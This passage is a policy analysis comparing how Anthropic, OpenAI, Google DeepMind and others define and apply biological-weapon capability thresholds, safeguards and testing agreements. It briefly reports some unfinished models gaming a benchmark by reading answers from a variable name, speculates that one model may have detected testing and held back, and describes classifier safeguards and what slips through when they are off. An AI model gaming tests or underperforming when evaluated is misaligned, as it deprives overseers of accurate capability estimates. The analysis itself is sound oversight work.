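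Anthropic's broader argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Karnofsky's escape clause would release a company from its promise only if a careless rival was close behind. Anthropic reversed that default and now promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good safety measures.

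Even those two promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. A biological finding alone, however alarming, does not trigger either promise. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this clarification does not oblige it to do so.

The new duties are mainly about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers its released models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. The policy now also includes a kind of marginal-risk clause. If a comparison with rivals' models plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors,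 must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

### CB-1 and CB-2

The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical backgrounds | A well-resourced team |
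| What the model can do | Significantly help them obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Replace the scarce experts whom the team would otherwise need to develop and use a new weapon |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats |
| What it recommends to the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |

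CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. The policy's footnotes explain some of the terms in CB-2. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but lack experts of whom there are perhaps only a few hundred in the world. The baseline is what such a team could do with the best AI models of 2023.

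These details make CB-2 more precise than most thresholds, but neither threshold has a number like Karnofsky's 10% chance of success. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same results show "significant" help or a model that could "functionally substitute" for an expert.

Anthropic has also changed what CB-2 measures. In March 2025 the corresponding threshold concerned models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises the wording just before May 2026 as covering help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing (*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*). On 26 May, in version 3.3, Anthropic replaced this with a test of whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. It said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

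A sensible argument for the change is that almost any good research tool gives some help to a team of experts, so a threshold based on assistance might cover models that add little danger. But a model can help such a team a great deal without replacing anyone, and two weeks after the change Anthropic had to classify a model that seemed to do this.

### Why the policy does not name the deciding tests

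The first version of the policy relied on evaluations that Anthropic specified in advance. Version 2.0, from October 2024, instead required Anthropic to argue from all the available evidence that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. The limits that Anthropic's testers used for Opus 4 were therefore working guides, and no single one was decisive under the policy.

Anthropic reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks, or could be triggered well before a model reached the level that mattered. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to practically approve each one beforehand. Earlier rules had caused similar difficulties. The first policy called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in a measure of training scale, but Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that nobody could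 yet predict one with confidence.

In Version 3, Anthropic likewise says that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.2 (April 2026) did not change this, but it strengthened outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Because reviewers would see the report after Anthropic had written it, they could criticise a threshold finding but not make one themselves.

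### How Anthropic applied the thresholds in 2026

CB-1 findings have become fairly routine. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, but that it treats Mythos 5 as having passed. It made the same finding for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These findings are precautionary, and they add little burden because the safeguards already exist. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the matching safeguards.

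Anthropic also saves work by comparing new models with earlier ones. If it has already shown that a stronger model is below a threshold, it can reasonably assume that a weaker one is too. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, released in the spring of 2026, were no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Anthropic based its overall conclusion about Opus 4.8 on that comparison.

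Anthropic announced Mythos 5 on 9 June. It was more capable than any model the company had trained before, so the comparison could not settle the matter. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and restricted Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to a few vetted partners.

The strongest evidence of CB-2 capability came from an exercise with six PhD biologists. Each worked with an expert in using language models, and each team had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists'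 advantage.

Six teams are too few to establish much. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five by chance. The result is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation that the model made the teams equal, but all of them used the model, so the exercise cannot show how far apart they would have been without it. The task also had a beneficial purpose and involved only planning. Even so, it came close to testing the question behind CB-2, which is whether a capable team still needs the specialist.

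Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It found the model too weak at open-ended idea generation and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. But it also thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success, and might already be able to replace experts in a few areas. If the threshold had been based on help to expert teams, Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed it.

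Anthropic added safeguards anyway. New classifiers detect requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older, weaker model, while vetted researchers can apply for access to the full capabilities. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. Anthropic had chosen broad coverage over precision so that it could launch sooner.

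These measures resemble what the policy prescribes for a model that crosses CB-2, which is safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, so the negative finding seems to have made little practical difference to users. But it made the measures voluntary, and Anthropic could have done less without breaking its policy. The company acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security for models that cross CB-2, but its own plan does not promise this.

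In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either.

### Judgement after the fact and fixed tests

The Opus 4 results give some support to Anthropic's case for flexibility, because relying on a single test would have given conflicting answers depending on the test. Opus 4 would have passed under the planning trial, since 2.53 is below 2.8, but Sonnet 3.7 would already have needed ASL-3 under the Virology Capabilities Test. A panel of experts reviewing all the evidence can notice that a trial is too small or a benchmark is saturated, which a fixed limit cannot take into account.

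Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is more quantitative than its biological ones, and one part of it depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic still had to revise the definition in April and again in July 2026, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A precise threshold for biological weapons might need just as many corrections, with less evidence to guide them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found the public evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical limit.

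The problem, as at Halyard, is that the company judges its own model. Anthropic's specialists write the analysis, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Outside experts contribute, but Anthropic runs most of the evaluations and decides how much weight to give each one. It can also rewrite the threshold, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change, and Anthropic publishes a list of the changes so outsiders can see them. CB-1 and CB-2 also appear in the separate framework Anthropic maintains to comply with laws such as California's SB 53, which may make some changes harder to treat as purely internal.

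To its credit, Anthropic chose in the two hardest cases, Opus 4 and Mythos 5, to add safeguards that a narrow reading of the results did not require. But it could still launch both models, so neither case shows what it would do if caution meant cancelling a release.

A policy could combine the two approaches by using fixed tests as a minimum. If a model exceeded a preset limit, the company would have to add safeguards. Its experts could add more based on other evidence, but could not waive those the test triggered. This would sometimes require safeguards for a harmless model, as the virology test might have done with Sonnet 3.7. That is probably acceptable if the safeguards are classifiers and monitoring, but not if the company must withdraw the model.

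### Warning levels and sudden jumps

A proposal from June 2026 would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add intermediate warning levels below and between them. Its premise is that companies applying the present thresholds are biased toward finding that a model has not crossed them, even when acting in good faith. A company can find that a model has not crossed CB-2 by identifying one step at which it is weak, but finding that it has crossed requires evidence about the entire path from design to use, which the company cannot ethically test. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5 fits this description, because the company relied on weaknesses in idea generation and error recovery even though the model was strong elsewhere.

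The warning levels would instead concern particular bottlenecks. A company would tie them to measurements, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it, and commit in advance to the results that trigger each level. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger safeguards, and the company would have to explain any decision not to add them.

The 2025 planning trial shows how a warning level might work. If Anthropic had set one at twice the unaided score, Opus 4 would have triggered it at 2.53 times, while Sonnet 4 (1.70) and Sonnet 3.7 (1.53) would not have. That matches the decisions Anthropic made, and the company would not have needed to argue that 2.53 is nearly 2.8. However, it is easy to choose a good limit once the results are known. The trial was also small enough that the true figure for Opus 4 could have been below 2, so a warning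 level would still produce some mistakes.

The proposal does not specify the levels, and setting them is the hardest part. If a company sets them too low, every new model will trigger them, as happened with the virology benchmarks, and people will stop taking them seriously. The levels would still improve on the present arrangement, because Anthropic's safeguards for Mythos 5 would then have followed from a commitment that outsiders could check. That commitment might not be enforceable, however, since Anthropic would remain free to rewrite it.

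Warning levels work best if models improve gradually. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. A model that improved abruptly could pass several warning levels at once. Comparing it with earlier models would be of little use, and a panel of experts with a few days to test it might not think to try its new abilities.

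Preparing early might help with that problem, which more detailed thresholds would not solve. It helped in 2025, when Anthropic started building the ASL-3 safeguards before it had tested the model that would need them. A company that expects a jump in capability could launch each new frontier model with strict biological safeguards and relax them only as evidence of safety accumulates. Anthropic came close to this with Fable 5, which meant sending many harmless biology questions to a weaker model.

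## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the search for common thresholds

Anthropic's decisions cover only its own models. Someone whom Claude refuses can try ChatGPT or Gemini, or download a model that nobody monitors, so the public's protection depends on several companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, have their own biological thresholds. These describe roughly the same danger as Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, but the wording differs enough that the same test results could oblige one company to act but not another.

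### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and it compares the model's help with what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can do all the engineering or synthesis for a biological threat without human involvement.

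METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's duties for the two levels alongside those of other companies. The duties start at different times. OpenAI may develop a High model under suitable security, but it promises not to deploy the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

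In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can use a browser and other software on a person's behalf. It was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but it activated the safeguards for a High model as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar precautionary finding for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

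OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had introduced the High classification for its most advanced product. By July 2026 it was applying the classification to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI's wording became firmer in November, when it "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "meet" the High threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). This did not change OpenAI's duties, because it already applied High safeguards to models it only treated as High. The firmer wording also does not seem to reflect a sudden improvement. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". After sixteen months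 of treating its models as High, OpenAI may have become more confident that they meet the threshold.

### What a High finding requires in practice

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biological requests and adds separate monitoring in case they don't. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology and passes them to a second model, which classifies the kind of help the user is getting and can block the answer. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for more permissive access, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

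These safeguards have become stricter, but they also block more harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a SecureBio test in which GPT-6 Astra, the September model, refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

Outside testing also found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested an early version with the monitoring classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own training to prevent harmful answers. The model refused 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests, though previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The classifiers blocked all of these requests whenever they were on, so ordinary users would have been unlikely to get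 this help, but anyone who bypassed the classifiers might have. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, four days after SecureBio's final report.

### Preparing for Critical

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning to prepare" for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology. It was developing four scenarios of how someone might misuse such a model. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out which obstacles to monitor. The obstacles included creative ideas, new designs and laboratory automation.

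Deciding when a model has crossed a threshold will be difficult. OpenAI used to have numerical limits for two tests of biological design, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. GPT-6 Astra scored far below both, with 0% on one test against a limit of 30%, and 11% on the other against a limit of 90%. OpenAI then retired both tests. In the first test, some unfinished versions of the model could work out the number of correct answers from a variable's name. The second used other AI models' predictions to decide what counted as correct, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy their mistakes. These are sound reasons to drop the tests, but an outsider who had relied on the 30% and 90% limits to hold OpenAI to its promise would now have nothing to check.

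*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's newer tests, by an outside company, Sequitur Research. The test uses harmless organisms and measures how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can complete alone. That is close to the second part of the Critical definition. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models were Critical in biology, but was "not so confident that they don't" deserve the label.

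A Critical finding would be much more disruptive than a High one, as OpenAI's experience with cyber capability shows. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in that area. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, required new tests before staff could use it, and paused any work that did not comply. A company that expects such interruptions to its own research has a motive to avoid the finding, especially when the threshold leaves room for judgement, though that motive did not stop OpenAI from making the finding for cyber.

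### Google DeepMind's single level

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Until 2025, a model reached this threshold if it could give a poorly resourced attacker significant help that substantially increased their ability to cause mass casualties. Under Version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

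Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. The revised threshold therefore requires an estimate of real-world damage, whereas OpenAI assesses what a model enables a person to do. In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. For that assessment, it used published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists to identify scenarios in which the model might help an attacker. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still cited the Gemini 3 Pro result in their comparison of the three companies.

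Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards to Gemini models during normal development, even if they have not reached a critical level. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, explains that these lower levels trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant. DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. According to ConductAtlas, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, DeepMind "aims to" tell the appropriate government authorities, which is weaker than a promise to tell them.

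OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High three months before DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, but the companies could have reached different conclusions even about identical models, because OpenAI was willing to act without definitive evidence and DeepMind had to judge whether the extra harm would be severe.

### How one company's safeguards depend on another's

This matters to people who use neither product. In an invented example, 1,000 people want help with a weapon, and only Halyard's model, Tern, can give it. If Halyard's safeguards stop 90% of them, 100 people get help. Stopping 99% would reduce this to 10.

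Now suppose that a rival called Petrel offers an equally capable model with safeguards that stop only half the people who try. Everyone Halyard stops goes to Petrel. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently of each other, 550 people get help from one model or the other. If Halyard goes from stopping 90% of people to stopping 99%, that number falls only to 505. Halyard has spent the same money and refused just as many legitimate biologists for half the benefit. If someone then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 1,000 people can get help whatever Halyard does.

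DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Anterola and colleagues argue that vague thresholds make the problem worse. If outsiders cannot compare two companies' thresholds, a company can launch faster or with fewer restrictions while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its rivals. The rivals then come under pressure to do the same.

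Two model releases in April 2026 show the difference a threshold can make, although for cyber rather than biological capabilities. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, which triggered safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the stronger model triggered no safeguards under it, and any precautions Anthropic took were voluntary.

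### Clauses that take rivals into account

Companies have responded to this problem with marginal-risk clauses. The case for them is reasonable, since strict filters on Halyard's model would frustrate scientists without stopping many attackers if a freely downloadable model already offers the same help. But every company could point to another's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause is fairly careful. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

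If Halyard only had to keep stronger safeguards than Petrel, it could weaken them from stopping 90% of people to stopping 51%. The number of people who get help from one model or the other would then rise from 550 to 745. The condition about overall risk should forbid this change, because the increase is meaningful. But it would permit the change if unprotected weights were already available, because 1,000 people would get help either way.

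The rule also prevents companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If Petrel adopted it too, Petrel could not respond to Halyard's cut with one of its own, because Petrel's safeguards would already be the weaker of the two. A company that has no such rule, or that releases its model weights, could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. So OpenAI's clause seems more likely to spread another company's low standard than to start a race to lower standards.

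This depends on OpenAI honestly applying conditions that are hard to check. A company needs to know how often a rival's safeguards fail to compare itself with that rival, and the rival has good reasons to keep that information private. The double approval that Anthropic requires for such decisions adds a second set of approvers but does not limit what they can approve. An outside auditor who could see both companies' data would be a better check than either clause provides.

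### Baselines that move

A company can also account for its rivals in the threshold itself, where the effect is less obvious. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which becomes harder to show once another model can do the same. Amazon considers whether a model helps "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI, and each new generation of models multiplies that chance by 1.5. Halyard's threshold is a doubling of the novice's chance. If Halyard compares each model with the best tools already on the market, the ratio is always 1.5 and no model crosses the threshold, even though the novice's chance reaches about 15% after five generations. If it compares every model with the original 2%, the second generation crosses the threshold with a ratio of 2.25.

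The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* recognises this problem, which it calls a "shifting goalpost". OpenAI avoids it by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023. The Forum worries, however, that a fixed year may become too inflexible, and it leaves the choice open. A fixed baseline seems better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, while rivals' models are more relevant to deciding which safeguards would help. A company that confuses the two questions can report that its model is not dangerous when it means that other models are equally dangerous.

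### Promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are the closest thing to a shared promise. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies were left to choose their own thresholds, so one could comply even if it set a threshold much higher than its rivals'.

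Four more companies had joined by December 2025. By then METR counted twelve published policies, which meant that many signatories had not published one. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to testing its models in a way that brings out their full abilities. These counts don't measure the quality of each policy, since a vague sentence counts the same as a detailed procedure.

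The companies also promised in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had not published a model card, the document that usually carries such information, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson had said on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. Google said it had tested the model before release. Because the Seoul commitments were voluntary, outsiders could not use them to make Google publish the card.

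### Agreement on words

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found a threshold that nearly all its members' frameworks already shared. The threshold is whether a model can significantly enable people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The details still vary between frameworks, as shown by the wording that METR and the Forum collected that year.

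| Company | Whom the model would help | What they could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research or tools |
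| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex biological and chemical work | Other public research or tools |
| Microsoft (High) | People with some scientific education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN weapon | Nothing specified |

The Forum admits that "significant", "meaningful" and "material" have no agreed definition, so each company has to decide how much help is too much. Which combination of test results should be enough is also unclear. The Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence and treating the shared threshold mainly as a way to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

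The companies agree much less about models that help experts. OpenAI (at its Critical level), Anthropic (at CB-2), Microsoft and Meta all have thresholds for models that help skilled people develop new weapons. DeepMind's framework has a single CBRN level, with no higher one for this kind of help. A model that greatly helped a team of specialists but did little for anyone else could therefore trigger a duty at OpenAI and none at DeepMind, unless DeepMind decided that its existing level covered the case.

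### Measuring expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace this partial agreement on wording with a common measurement. They wanted a minimum threshold that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. Companies could still adopt stricter ones.

For misuse, they start with a simple formula:

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a successful attack, measured in casualties for biological attacks. An analyst works out the risk with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. The analyst can also apply the formula to different types of attack separately and add up the results.

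The researchers then multiply the total harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for ordinary public access through a company's service and lower if the company restricts access to vetted users. It can be above 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy them, train them further and remove the safeguards. The threshold therefore takes the release decision into account, whereas OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe only what a model can do.

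P is the most important term for a capability threshold. The researchers divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and an attacker has to complete all of them. P is therefore the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier stages. The probabilities are conditional because people who succeed at one difficult stage tend to be better at the next.

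An attacker could complete some stages by more than one route, and the calculation has to account for this. If two routes each have an independent 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. An analyst who considered only one route would estimate 30% and understate the risk. Anterola and colleagues think two of the six stages have such alternatives, though they accept that experts disagree about how many routes are realistic.

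### How two thresholds can disagree

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the six stages. P, the chance of completing all six, is then about 1.6% (0.5⁶). If an AI model raises the chance to 90% for two of the stages, perhaps because they mostly require information, P rises to about 5.1% (0.9² × 0.5⁴).

In a second case, one of the stages that the model doesn't affect is much harder, with a success probability of only 0.05. The same model raises P from 0.0016 to 0.0051.

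| | P without the model | P with the model | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other stages at 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0506 | 3.24 | 3.5 percentage points |
| One other stage at 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.0051 | 3.24 | 0.35 percentage points |

The model makes success 3.24 times as likely in both cases, because the hard stage reduces the chance of success by the same factor with or without the model. But the absolute risk is one tenth as large in the second case. A threshold that applies when a model doubles an attacker's chances would cover both cases, while one that applies when a model adds at least one percentage point would cover only the first.

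Multiplying these probabilities by N and H gives the expected harm. With two attempts a year and 1,000 casualties from each success, the model would add 70 expected casualties a year in the first case and 7 in the second. If the threshold were 50, only the first case would cross it. If releasing the weights multiplied the added harm by ten, the model in the second case would also add 70 casualties a year, so the company could offer it as a monitored service but could not release its weights.

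This is probably partly why OpenAI's and DeepMind's findings are hard to compare. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help to a novice is closer to a ratio, since a threefold improvement sounds meaningful whatever the starting point, while DeepMind's depends on the absolute amount of harm. In the second case, OpenAI could reasonably call the model High while DeepMind reasonably found that it had not reached its critical level. Anterola and colleagues make the same observation about the two companies' cyber thresholds.

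A ratio can raise the alarm about a negligible risk. An absolute measure is only as good as the estimate for the hardest stage, which nobody can measure safely. A company that believes a physical stage will stay hard can also use an absolute measure to excuse a model that helps a great deal with other stages. If new laboratory equipment raised the 0.05 probability to 0.5, the risk in the second case would increase tenfold without any change to the AI model. Anterola and colleagues cite biological design tools and automated laboratories as reasons to expect physical obstacles to weaken. They consider the reassurance from hard physical stages temporary and say that someone should keep checking whether it still holds.

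### Why biology has no common floor yet

The researchers did propose a minimum threshold for cyber. Before 2026 no model had completed the whole simulated network attack, so they suggested that companies should strengthen safeguards once a model can complete it at all under fixed test conditions. This threshold is easy to recognise, and outsiders can check it.

They could not do the same for biology because there are almost no modern, sophisticated biological attacks to study, whereas cyber researchers can check their estimates against records of real attacks. N is close to zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and H is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the probability for each stage, but they have no records to test those estimates against.

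No existing test fills the gap either. A suitable test would have to cover every stage of the process, leave room for better models to score higher, and have support from more than one company. Virology questions cover only part of the process. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering all of it, but other laboratories cannot repeat them independently. In one series of these trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under a limit of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so this difference could easily be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could have.

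Anterola and colleagues therefore describe how a floor would work once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage and how uncertain they are, and a computer would run many simulations using those estimates. The floor would apply if the ratio of P with the model to P without it exceeded a preset limit, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. This seems to mean that one simulation in ten would be enough to trigger the floor, which makes it quite precautionary. The increase in P would also have to come mainly from the hardest physical stages.

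That last condition is debatable. The researchers don't want the floor to apply when a model only gives better planning advice, which they say would leave P unchanged. But under their own formula, an improvement at any stage raises P in proportion, as the invented example shows. A model that raised two easy stages from 0.5 to 0.9 would more than triple the attacker's chances and still stay under their floor. Their condition makes more sense if the concern is absolute risk, but then a direct limit on absolute risk would be clearer.

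A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on better estimates for the European Union's AI Act, with the nonprofit SaferAI responsible for the risk models. Companies could make their findings easier to compare before that work is finished. OpenAI and DeepMind could agree on a baseline year, and each could report whether its newest model crosses the other's threshold as well as its own. This would require little more than some extra analysis, and it would show whether the two companies disagree about their models or only word their thresholds differently.

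Comparison alone would not make a company add safeguards. Auditors would need access to private information, such as how often users get past the safeguards and how well a company protects its weights. Someone would also need the power to act on what the auditors found. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing body has that role for a minimum standard shared by all companies.

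## Testing agreements, user terms and other contracts

A contract could supply some of what a shared minimum standard lacks. Without new legislation, it can give an outsider access to a company's private information and the right to sue if the company ignores what the outsider finds. AI developers already have agreements with government testers and terms of use for their users. But the testing agreements leave a developer free to ignore a bad result, and the terms of use mostly bind the user.

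### What the testing agreements promise

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

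CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI policy. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would normally block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

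The announcement does not mention how long before a launch CAISI receives a model, or any power to delay the launch. It calls the changes that may follow a test "voluntary product improvements".

Britain's agreements are similar. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs UK AISI, Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". The *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* has the same disclaimer, and mentions a new programme for sharing technical information only as a possibility. DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* provides for continued joint research on capabilities and security risks.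 UK AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the agreement's initial topics as monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effect on the economy, so biology was not an early priority.

Agreements like these can still change what companies do. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems. A company that invites testers in presumably wants to fix any faults they find, at least when the fix is easy. But if acting on a finding would mean calling off a launch, a non-binding memorandum gives the tester no way to make the company act.

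Even access to the models depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the developer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. The administration reversed this in October 2026. If OpenAI had complied, Britain could not have sued for access, because their memorandum binds neither side.

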